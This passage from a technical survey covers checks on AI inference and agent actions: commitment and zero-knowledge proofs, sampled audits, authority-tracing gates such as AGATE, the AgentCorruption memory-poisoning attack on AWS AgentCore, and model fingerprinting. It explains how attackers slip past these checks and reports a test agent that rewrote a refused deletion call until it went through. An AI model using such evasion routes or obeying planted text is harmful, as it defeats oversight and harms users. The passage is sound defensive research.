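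An honest run of another software package deviated about as much as the 8-bit compression the check was meant to catch. The main baseline excludes that package because including it would have hidden the compression. As a result, an honest provider using the package might fail the check.

Averaging can also help attackers who change only a few tokens. A wholly rewritten message should stand out quickly, but one changed account number in a batch of 5,000 tokens may barely move the average. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors side by side, including some that give more weight to rare, large deviations.

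Another version compares compressed hidden states and needs no shared seed. In tests, it detected 4-bit compression of the model after two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model wrote the text.

All these methods require the weights, so only the owner of a closed model can use them. That is often enough to detect a takeover of the owner's own servers.

Verifiers can save work by checking only some answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model across computers owned by strangers, describes using TOPLOC for random audits. Each audit ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and contributors lost rewards for invalid work. That penalty deters people who want to be paid repeatedly. But a hijacker may need only one altered answer, which would escape 99% of the time if the verifier audited 1% of answers. At that rate, someone who altered 300 answers would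 have about a 5% chance of avoiding every audit.

### Committing to the intermediate values

A verifier without a GPU can't rerun a large model. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server instead produces a cryptographic commitment. This is a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it, so the server can't change the data later.

The server runs the model, turns the numbers from each layer into a polynomial, and sends a commitment to that polynomial with the answer. The verifier chooses which values to inspect only after receiving the commitment. The server then reveals those values with a short proof that they match the commitment. The verifier uses the public weights to recalculate the values from their committed inputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It sees the prompt, the answer and the revealed values, but not the other intermediate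 values.

The proof relies on a fact from school algebra. If a polynomial f has the value y at the point w, then f(X) − y divides exactly by X − w:

f(X) − y = q(X) · (X − w)

For example, let f(X) = X² + 1, which equals 5 when X is 2. Subtracting 5 leaves X² − 4, which is (X + 2)(X − 2). If the server falsely claimed the value 6, subtracting it would leave X² − 5, which is not divisible by X − 2. The verifier tests the equation at a point that nobody knows, using encrypted values. TensorCommitments uses polynomials with several variables, one for each dimension of the data, and its proof contains one quotient per variable.

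For LLaMA2-13B, the server took an extra 98.6 milliseconds on a 10.2-second answer (0.97%), and the verifier took 12 milliseconds (0.12%). Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. They had designed many of these attacks to leave the last layer, the only one TOPLOC examines, almost unchanged.

The low cost comes from inspecting only a sample. Suppose the attacker has altered one layer, the verifier selects that layer with probability p, and a share r of its values are wrong by more than the tolerance. If the verifier tests k values, the chance that it accepts the answer is at most about:

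1 − p · [1 − (1 − r)^k]

If a verifier checks half of all answers and samples 20 values from each, an altered answer with errors outside the tolerance in 10% of its values can pass up to 56% of the time. If all the errors are within the tolerance, sampling more values does not help.

An attacker who knows which layers the verifier tends to check can alter the others. When the verifier always checked the layers judged most influential, every attack of this kind went undetected, though only 4% changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20% of attacks went undetected, and 11% of all attacks both went undetected and changed the output. The method also requires an honest setup, because anyone who learned the secret point could forge proofs.

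### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of the model's computation without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves for each answer that the model produced the output from the input using weights that match the commitment. The verifier sees the input, the output, the proof and usually the model's architecture.

Checking such a proof can take much less computation than repeating the original work. Suppose a server claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector v, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times v. This takes far less computation than multiplying two matrices, and a wrong C will almost always fail the test. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which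 a TEE checks an untrusted GPU's work this way. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random tests to equations describing the entire model.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA2-13B. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so many machines can work in parallel. Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Sable* (2026) proves bit-exact inference over 16,384 tokens on a single GPU. The intermediate values would fill several terabytes, so it discards most of them and recalculates each layer when needed. It still uses 72 gigabytes of GPU memory and 174 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

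FlashProve, an open-source system from 2026, can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that its proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as prefill on a server with eight H100 GPUs. According to Song, FlashProve and similar systems also prove an integer version of the model, while the provider normally serves a floating-point version. The two versions can choose different tokens when scores are nearly tied. When that happens, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave, so requiring exact arithmetic causes another kind of false alarm.

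### Proving a random sample

FlashProve-Next proves parts of the computation the server actually performed. The provider commits in advance to its weights, hidden system prompt and rule for choosing tokens. It serves answers with its usual software and records the intermediate values. After each answer, it commits to the record, and a random draw selects the pieces it must prove. The proof recalculates each piece from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next. It allows a margin based on how each operation rounds.

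Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models. However, the margin has to fit the software's settings. With a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, three-quarters of the tested rows from two kinds of layer fell outside the margin, so an honest provider who left that setting on would fail the check.

The strictest version draws 105 samples from each of three pools, one for processing the prompt, one for computing the answer and one for choosing tokens. If at least half of a pool is bad, the probability that none of its 105 samples is bad is at most 0.5^105. Even a provider who could try 2^64 times would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of avoiding detection.

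A provider who keeps the bad share just below half can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to one-tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proving an answer is slow even with the higher threshold. In a lighter configuration with 153 samples, a small Qwen model took 5.5 seconds to answer and the proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long. Song therefore proposes proving about 1% of answers, which would roughly double the provider's total computing. Only some answers would be checked, but the proofs would apply to the provider's normal service and let it keep its weights and system prompt secret.

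The table compares the systems' overhead. Baser and colleagues measured the first three systems on LLaMA2-13B, and Song reports the figures for the other two. The last two multiples are relative to different baselines, so they can't be used to judge which system is faster.

| System | Extra work for the server | Work for the verifier | What the verifier needs besides the input and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
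| TOPLOC | 141 milliseconds | 81 milliseconds on a GPU | The weights |
| TensorCommitments | 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) | 12 milliseconds without a GPU | The public weights and setup data |
| zkLLM | 803 seconds | 4 seconds without a GPU | A commitment to the weights |
| FlashProve | 71 to 93 times prefill time | Checking a proof | A commitment to the weights |
| FlashProve-Next | About 103 times the time to answer | 11 seconds on a CPU | A commitment to the weights, system prompt and sampling rule |

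FlashProve-Next is a poor defence against a hijacker who makes only small changes to the output. Song explicitly excludes such changes by a provider who has run the full computation. Replacing half the tokens of every answer is an extreme way to cut costs, but an attacker may need to change only a few tokens to redirect a payment or alter a command.

A proof about private weights also means little unless the commitment to those weights is tied to a known model, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack*.

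### A hijacked prompt run faithfully

These checks can expose a takeover that replaces the model or interferes with its computation. Because they test the run that produced a particular answer, they can detect a change made in memory after launch, which a launch measurement would miss. However, their tolerance for small numerical differences may hide a minor edit to the weights that a file hash would catch. A dormant backdoor could be especially hard to find if the retrained model computes nearly the same numbers as the original until its trigger phrase appears. An operator who can run both kinds of check has good reason to do so.

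Whether these checks can detect a change to the prompt depends on where the verifier gets its copy. If the verifier uses the approved system prompt kept by the operator, a hidden addition by the server will cause a mismatch, as in the taco test. If the verifier accepts the server's account of what the model read, both copies will contain the addition and the numbers will match.

Replaying a run on the claimed model does not detect prompt injection, even when the verifier has an accurate copy of the prompt, because the planted text was part of the model's input. In the ADK case, a verifier could have replayed the triage agent's run with the stranger's pull request in the prompt. The claimed model would have produced the same comment to the privileged agent, so the check would have passed.

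## Tracing an action to the agent and person that authorised it

Login and signature checks can't show whose instructions the triage agent followed when it wrote the comment either. A valid login shows that a request came with an account's credential, and a valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. An agent that follows planted text still has its own credential and key, so its requests pass both checks.

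### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into using its authority for an unintended purpose. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on this failure in agent software, credits the term to a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

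*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents make the problem harder. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules. Authority passes through a chain of people, operators, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, which access checks do not screen for commands.

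### One request across two agents

The same paper describes a request passing through such a chain. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that hands work to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the emails contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who called it, but the call contains no record that the request came from an email.

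To make the cause visible, both agents' harnesses would have to keep four things and pass them along with the request.

| What to record | Orchestrator | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Originating person | The user, with the original wording of the request | The same user, copied from the orchestrator's signed message |
| Delegated authority | Read the inbox and write a summary | The same limits or tighter ones, so no payments |
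| Untrusted text | The emails it read, with a hash of each | The email that supplied the payment details |
| Approval | None needed for reading | None on file for this payment, so stop and ask the user |

The second row can prevent the payment even if nobody recognises the planted text. Write A₀ for the set of actions the user authorised and Aₙ for the set available to the nth agent in the chain. If each agent can pass on only what it received, or less, then:

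Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₀

Payments are not in A₀, so no agent further down can acquire the right to make one. The rule gives less protection if the user asked for the invoices to be paid, because payments are then in A₀. If an email swaps in the attacker's account number, the resulting payment is still within the limits unless those limits also name the payee.

The third row is the hardest to fill in. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends storing the tool, its arguments, its result and whatever later used that result, so that an investigator can work back from the payment to the email. But a model reads its whole context at once, so if the orchestrator had read forty emails, an accurate log would list all forty as possible influences. An account number that appears in only one email narrows the search, but a paraphrased instruction may leave no such clue.

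### Identities, credentials and signed messages

These records are only useful if each entry identifies one instance. If five copies of an agent share an account, the log shows only the account, and revoking the account's access stops all five. The user's identity also has to stay separate from the agent's. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server*, a blog post, describes a system for clinicians that uses three identities for each request: one for the application, one for the clinician and one for the running workload. The system exchanges the clinician's token for further credentials as needed and stores no permanent passwords or keys.

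An operator can also require an instance to pass a check before it receives a credential. The instance creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation report. An issuing service checks the report, then grants a credential that works only with that key pair and expires after, say, fifteen minutes. To renew it, the instance has to pass the check again. A thief who copies the credential but not the private key can't use it. Attestation doesn't detect planted text that the instance reads later, so an instance that has read such text can still renew its credential.

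*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard since 2020, covers passing authority from one party to another. An agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for them. If that agent delegates to another, the next token can also list the earlier agents. But under the standard, earlier agents are listed for information only, and services are to base access decisions on the user and the current agent. In the invoice example, a payment service that follows the standard could log the orchestrator's part in the request but would not refuse the payment because of it.

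Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different makers, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and how to log in to it. The publisher can sign the card, which helps a caller avoid sending requests to an impostor. A2A leaves each operator to decide what a logged-in caller may do, and a signed card doesn't show why a particular request was made.

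Official work specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking for comments on applying existing standards to agents. On 30 April, NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance by cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance lists reduced accountability among the main risks and advises organisations to build in controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. Starting with lower-risk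 tasks is sensible while operators still can't reliably trace an action to its cause.

### AgentCorruption

A separate identity limits the damage only if its permissions are narrow. On 8 October 2026, the security firm Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform where Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers run agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a chat message to one public agent was enough to obtain that agent's temporary cloud credentials, which also worked outside the platform.

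Each agent ran isolated in its own small virtual machine, but the role that AgentCore attached by default gave it access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. With one agent's credentials, the researchers could download the other agents' code, read private conversations, retrieve stored keys and call internal agents that were never meant to be public. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists the post on this part of the attack as "One Role to Rule Them All".

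The researchers also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents take instructions from an outside address before each answer. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the memory entries stayed, and users kept talking to what looked like their company's own agent. Cornelißen notes that a narrow custom role would have limited the damage to the first agent.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier found that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with privileges across the whole account. Zenity reported the default role to AWS in January 2026. It found the permissions unchanged on 22 June but much narrower on 29 September, when the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets. AWS says the behaviour was expected and documented, and not a vulnerability.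 Customers may well have read the documentation without realising that a public chatbot's role gave it access to their internal agents.

### Rules on which agent may call which

A permitted-call rule names the agents that may invoke a given agent or tool, and the system refuses all other calls. AWS lets customers attach such policies to AgentCore resources, and in one of its examples a tenant's calls must arrive over a private network connection. In the ADK case, a rule against the triage agent invoking the privileged agent would have stopped the attack, as long as the gate could detect that the triage agent had posted the comment.

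Such rules need to be enforced outside the prompt. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the training organisation SANS consider instructions in a prompt to be only suggestions, and that they see the real control as denying whatever the operator has not expressly allowed. In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, which applies fixed rules to agents' actions using automated reasoning, a mathematical method for proving that a system obeys a rule. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as reasoning that an agent that errs 0.1% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. (If the errors are independent, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ gives 37%.) The same arithmetic applies to a language model that checks other agents' messages.

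Attackers also deliberately exploit a checker's errors. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) finds that hijacks can get past defences that check whether each message between agents fits the user's goal, even when an advanced model does the checking. The paper attributes this partly to vague definitions of what "fits" and partly to the checker having only some of the context.

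Their proposed fix, ControlValve, borrows from control-flow integrity, a technique that stops an ordinary program from jumping to places its author never intended. ControlValve generates a graph of the permitted sequences of agent calls and rules for when each call is acceptable, then enforces both on every run. In the invoice example, the graph for a summary would contain the orchestrator and the mail reader but no path to the finance agent, so the planted request could not reach that agent however reasonable it sounded. If the task does include payments, the path has to exist, and protection depends on the rules attached to it. Tasks with unpredictable steps are also difficult, because loosening the graph to avoid blocking useful work lets more attacks through.

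### AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines records of authority with records of where data came from. It is a gate in the agent's harness that applies fixed checks to tool calls before they run, without using a language model to decide.

AGATE accepts authority only from the operator's written declarations and from approvals that the harness reports. Text in a document, a memory file or another agent's message can't create an approval. AGATE relies on its own code and stored records, the adapters that connect it to each harness, and the parts of the harness that intercept calls and deliver approvals, so someone who controlled those could defeat it.

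An approval applies to one exact request. When an agent tries to call tool t with arguments a, AGATE computes the hash H(t, a) and looks for an unexpired approval that has the same session and hash and at least one use left. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. Changing any argument, such as the payee, changes the hash, so the agent has to request a new approval.

For data, AGATE keeps fingerprints of what the agent has read, taken from overlapping stretches of 12 characters, and notes the source of each. When a call would send material across a protected boundary, such as to an outside website, the gate compares the outgoing fields with these fingerprints. A call of this kind goes through the following steps:

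1. AGATE refuses the call if the operator has banned the tool.
2. It looks for a matching approval or a general permission for the tool. If there is neither, the call needs approval.
3. It refuses the call if the outgoing data matches a source that may not flow to that destination.
4. It refuses six known dangerous forms of command, and enforces any limits on amounts or resources.
5. If the agent has already tried the same operation on the same target, the call needs fresh approval.

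When no person is available to approve a call, AGATE refuses it and keeps it for the operator to review. It similarly saves writes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator accepts them. This could have helped against planted memories like those in AgentCorruption, but only for writes that pass through the harness. The thief in that case used stolen credentials from outside.

Zhang and colleagues do not give an overall blocking rate. Their closest figures come from 12 simulated business tasks in which planted material was meant to trigger a refund, a deletion or a message. The agent made the targeted call in 2 of the 12 tasks on a harness where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a second harness where AGATE could only flag them. The difference can't be attributed to AGATE alone, because the harnesses differed in other ways and one instruction reached only the second. In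 some of the other ten tasks on the first harness, the agent may never have tried the call.

One of the two calls was harmless because the message went to the person the user intended. The other was a real bypass in a mailbox cleanup task, which involved a forged note of the user's approval for permanent deletion. AGATE refused the first attempt because the data matched the note. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and the deletion call went through.

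Which check refuses an action depends on how much the operator allows in advance. Zhang and colleagues reran the 12 tasks under three settings and counted refusals.

| Tools allowed in advance | All refusals | For lack of authority | Because of the data or file path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| A minimal list for each task | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The counts measure refusals, and one attack can produce several. With no tools allowed in advance, AGATE refused a refund that relied on a forged standing approval, because no real approval existed. With all 22 tools allowed, the agent already had permission to use the refund tool, so only the data check could block the refund. An operator who allows tools broadly for convenience therefore relies on the data check, which the mailbox agent bypassed.

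The data check also produces most of the false alarms. AGATE made 8 refusals across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five came from legitimate reuse of text the agent had read, two came from files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. With so few tasks, the true share of harmless tasks that trigger a refusal could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The experiment did not measure how many of the six tasks the agent still finished. An earlier version also refused calls whose descriptions repeated something the agent had read, and limiting the comparison to the fields that transmit data removed all four of those errors.

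Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested AGATE against an attacker who knows its checks. Such an attacker would have an obvious target in its character matching, and the researchers acknowledge that rewriting or translating the text can defeat it. A stricter approval policy would be harder to get around but would interrupt the user more often.

AGATE stores the grounds for each decision with the agent's actions so that investigators can examine them. Rebuilding the history from the stored events gave the same result as the live record in all 63 test scenarios on both harnesses. This shows that the records are consistent, but they may still be incomplete. On a third harness, one tool's effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the log contained no event for that effect.

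## Behavioural fingerprints of a model

A customer who uses a model over the internet can usually see only the text it returns, not its hardware, weights or harness. That text can help identify the model. Models trained differently tend to produce different wording, layouts and answers, and these patterns form a behavioural fingerprint. If an instance's fingerprint doesn't match the expected model's, somebody may have replaced the weights, or another model may be answering in the instance's place.

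Most researchers in this area are trying to detect dishonest resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (internet addresses where a provider serves a model) sold by three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but can't prove it.

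### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a verifier can compare two sources of text. The test uses 25 prompts, each made of a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia and an instruction to continue the paragraph. The verifier sends each prompt about ten times to the service under test and about ten times to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the verifier's own machine. This produces 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each source.

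The verifier then measures how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which both have the same token. Write S_ref for the average similarity between two reference answers, S_api for the average between two of the service's answers, and S_mix for the average between one answer from each source. The test statistic is:

D = S_ref + S_api − 2 · S_mix

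Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two of the service's answers share 14, and a mixed pair shares 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9, or 8. If the same model had written all the answers, mixed pairs would be about as similar as the others, and D would be close to zero.

The null hypothesis is that both sources produce the same answers with the same probabilities. Even when it is true, chance will move D away from zero, so the verifier needs a threshold. It can set one by pooling the 500 answers, shuffling their source labels, and recalculating D many times. The shuffled values show how large D gets when the source makes no difference. If the real D is larger than 95% of them, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis. The test will wrongly reject a genuine copy about 5% of the time.

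When Gao and colleagues compressed a model's weights or added a watermark, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time. It also detected retraining more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. If two models divide text differently, the test must compare characters instead of tokens. This version detected every swap between unrelated models, but for some pairs within the Llama family it succeeded only about 75% of the time.

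"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the weights Meta had released, and some of these differed as much as an entirely different model's answers would have. The test couldn't show why, and only two of the nine companies running the endpoints had disclosed any change that would affect the answers, such as compression.

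Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that two genuine copies of one model can differ widely even at a reputable provider. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tests of this kind check only whether the answers fit the model's usual distribution, whereas re-execution with a shared seed checks a particular run.

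### A few chosen questions

A verifier who doesn't know which model to expect can try to pick it out of a list. LLMmap, from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), sends the model eight questions and passes the answers to a classifier trained on responses from 42 model versions. It identified the right version more than 95% of the time.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt or settings. Asking a model its name doesn't work, because many models give the wrong one; Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for instance, answered that it was GPT-4. Asking about the size of its training set works better because, although the model will probably make up a figure, different models make up different ones.

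LLMmap is less accurate on altered models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on tracing 22 suspect models to the models they came from. The true parent ranked first for 5 and in the top three for 11. Tracing a model's parent is harder than LLMmap's original task, but closer to what a verifier faces when an attacker has retrained a familiar model.

### One-word answers

A verifier can learn about a model from one-word answers if it asks the same question many times. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) reports on 165 models' answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". The answers were far from random. Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o moved between 42, 37 and 57.

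Bruckner used ten such requests in four languages and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over the 40 combinations of request and language. It is 0 when two models give the same answers equally often and 1 when they have no answers in common. A verifier accepts a claimed identity if the distance from a trusted reference is below a threshold.

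Loosening the threshold rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more impostors. At the threshold where these two error rates are equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with only eight, which require about 120 one-word answers. The smaller test is short enough to repeat daily, but even the full test would give an operator about 73 false alarms for every 1,000 genuine endpoints checked at that threshold.

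The reference also has to come from a similar deployment. Two samples from one deployment were typically 0.14 apart, samples of the same model from two providers 0.23, and samples of two different models 0.46. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that served the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, and did not measure how fingerprints change over several months.

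### Allowing for differences between honest providers

Providers can change a model's answers without replacing it. They choose the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add their own system prompts, often without documenting any of it. A test that treats one deployment as the standard may therefore flag an honest provider that configured the model differently.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that can detect when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The verifier needs the claimed model's weights, but needs only ordinary text from the provider.

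The verifier runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising the text is. The surprisal of a token, s, is high when the model gave it a low probability. At each position the verifier also calculates the surprisal the model would expect on average, H, and its variance, σ². Summing over the tokens of an answer gives its score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer typical of the model scores near zero. Raising the temperature makes every answer more surprising, so the verifier tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the whole batch's scores average closest to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by a provider's settings. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually, so the verifier counts the answers that still score above 3.

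To set the threshold, the verifier generates honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and simulates many audits of each. For each configuration, it finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 requests, this gave thresholds of 5 to 8 unusual answers. Too narrow a range of configurations can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

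The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints serving a Qwen or Gemma model, and it stayed below 1% on 23 of them. But this group excludes ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. On longer answers, the test flagged five of the six Gemma endpoints among those ten in 13% to 53% of audits, though their providers may well have been honest too.

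The table shows how often the test detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Long | 41% | 69% | 93% |
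| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | Long | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller Gemma model | Short | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller Gemma model | Long | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A few hundred requests are enough to detect most substitutes, but the previous release of the same model can go almost undetected. When Mei and colleagues calibrated Model Equality Testing to accept the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions tested with 200 requests.

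These figures describe a provider that steadily substitutes another model for a share of requests. Ten per cent of 200 requests is about 20 answers, and with a threshold of 7, the test raises an alarm only if at least eight answers look unusual. A hijacker who replaced the model for a single exchange would produce far too few unusual answers to raise the alarm.

### Fingerprints that spread between models

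All these tests treat a fingerprint as a fixed property of a model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) showed that a model that takes over a conversation from another model picks up some of the earlier model's style.

In the experiments, a relay passed the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer was paying for, then sent the rest to a cheaper one. The substitute received the full conversation so far, including the first model's replies. Tian had trained a classifier to recognise 11 models by their text and set its threshold to flag about 5% of genuine replies.

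When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier detected 97% of DeepSeek's replies in conversations it had held from the start, but only 72% after it took over partway through. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. GPT-6.1 Sol was harder to impersonate this way, as detection of DeepSeek's replies fell only from 98% to 92%.

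Across ten pairs of models, the classifier's score for the first model rose by an average of 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds it gives to the wrong model by nearly 700. To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies but kept the next request the same. Having another model paraphrase the replies removed a large part of the shift. Rewriting them in the style of a third model pulled the substitute towards that third model. Copying explains little of this, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences came from the earlier conversation. The effect was still present six turns after the handoff.

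A long conversation also changes how a genuine model answers. Gemma's "random" digit was 3 in 94% of cases in fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. A verifier with references from fresh conversations would therefore have flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session, and the genuine Sonnet in 28%. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected each of the nine models in at least 55% of trials.

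Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, is to give the reference model the same history. At each turn under test, the verifier sends the whole conversation to the official model m times and ranks the suspect reply among the official ones by how much each resembles the claimed model. If r official replies resemble it less than the suspect reply does, then, leaving ties aside:

u = (r + V) / (m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the suspect reply comes from the claimed model, every rank is equally likely, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A small u suggests that the reply came from a substitute model.

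One turn gives weak evidence. With four official replies, a suspect reply that ranks last gets a p-value u drawn at random between 0 and 0.2, so u falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The verifier therefore combines several turns by calculating −2 Σ ln u. Over four turns, a genuine instance has a 5% chance of a total above 15.5. An instance whose replies ranked last in all four turns would exceed 15.5 about 96% of the time.

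In the main test, with Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. The detection rate ranged from 57% to 97% depending on the pair of models. A version with a different similarity measure detected every substitute at a false positive rate of 5%, though Tian added that analysis after seeing the main results. Checking four turns takes 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

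The official replies also have to be recent. In an earlier run that collected them two to four days late, LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. In trials on open models, a relay that knew how the verifier scored replies reduced detection from 90% to 78%. When the relay replaced only about a quarter of the later turns, LINEUP detected the substitution after eight turns just 35% of the time.

These results suggest that fingerprinting may be less reliable for agents that work in groups. Most of the text in such an agent's context may come from other agents. A substitute could come to sound like the agent it replaced, and a genuine agent could drift far enough from its baseline to cause a false alarm. If several agents drift towards a common style, it also becomes harder to tell which one wrote a message.

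The strength of these effects between working agents is unknown. In Tian's experiments, the other model's words replaced the substitute's own earlier replies. Agents more often receive each other's text as messages or files, which may influence their style less. A small trial with an agent-style system prompt gave similar detection rates, but only 1% of replies called a tool, and no tools ran.

To apply LINEUP to an agent, a verifier needs the exact context the agent had, including every message and tool result. The harness can supply this if it keeps complete logs and the attacker has not altered them.

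### Tool choices and working habits

An agent's actions can also help identify its underlying model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's preferences among tools. The test gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could do the job equally well, then records which one it calls. The full test uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times, with the tools in random order.

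The proportions of each choice form the fingerprint, and the test statistic is the squared distance between two fingerprints. Shuffling the labels sets the threshold, as in Model Equality Testing. The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. It also separated nine closed OpenAI models from one another. Replacing the tools' names with random ones made no difference in a smaller trial with 12 models, so the preferences don't depend only on familiar brand names.

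Coding agents have other habits that a verifier can record. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) gives agents small programming tasks and observes whether they check their changes, how they react when a test fails temporarily, and whether they follow the user's instructions or an outdated test when the two conflict. Two agents can produce the same correct patch and still differ in all of these habits.

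*Say Shibboleth* (2026) applies behavioural fingerprinting to agents that carry out attacks. Its trap requires an agent to write a justification, for example in a change ticket, before it can use certain tools. A few sentences of free prose reveal much more about the model than a short command does. This could help against credential theft, where the attacker's own agent acts under a stolen identity. If a company's agents all run on Claude and the ticket reads like the work of a Qwen model, the company should investigate. A thief who used the same model and harness as the victim would be much harder to detect.

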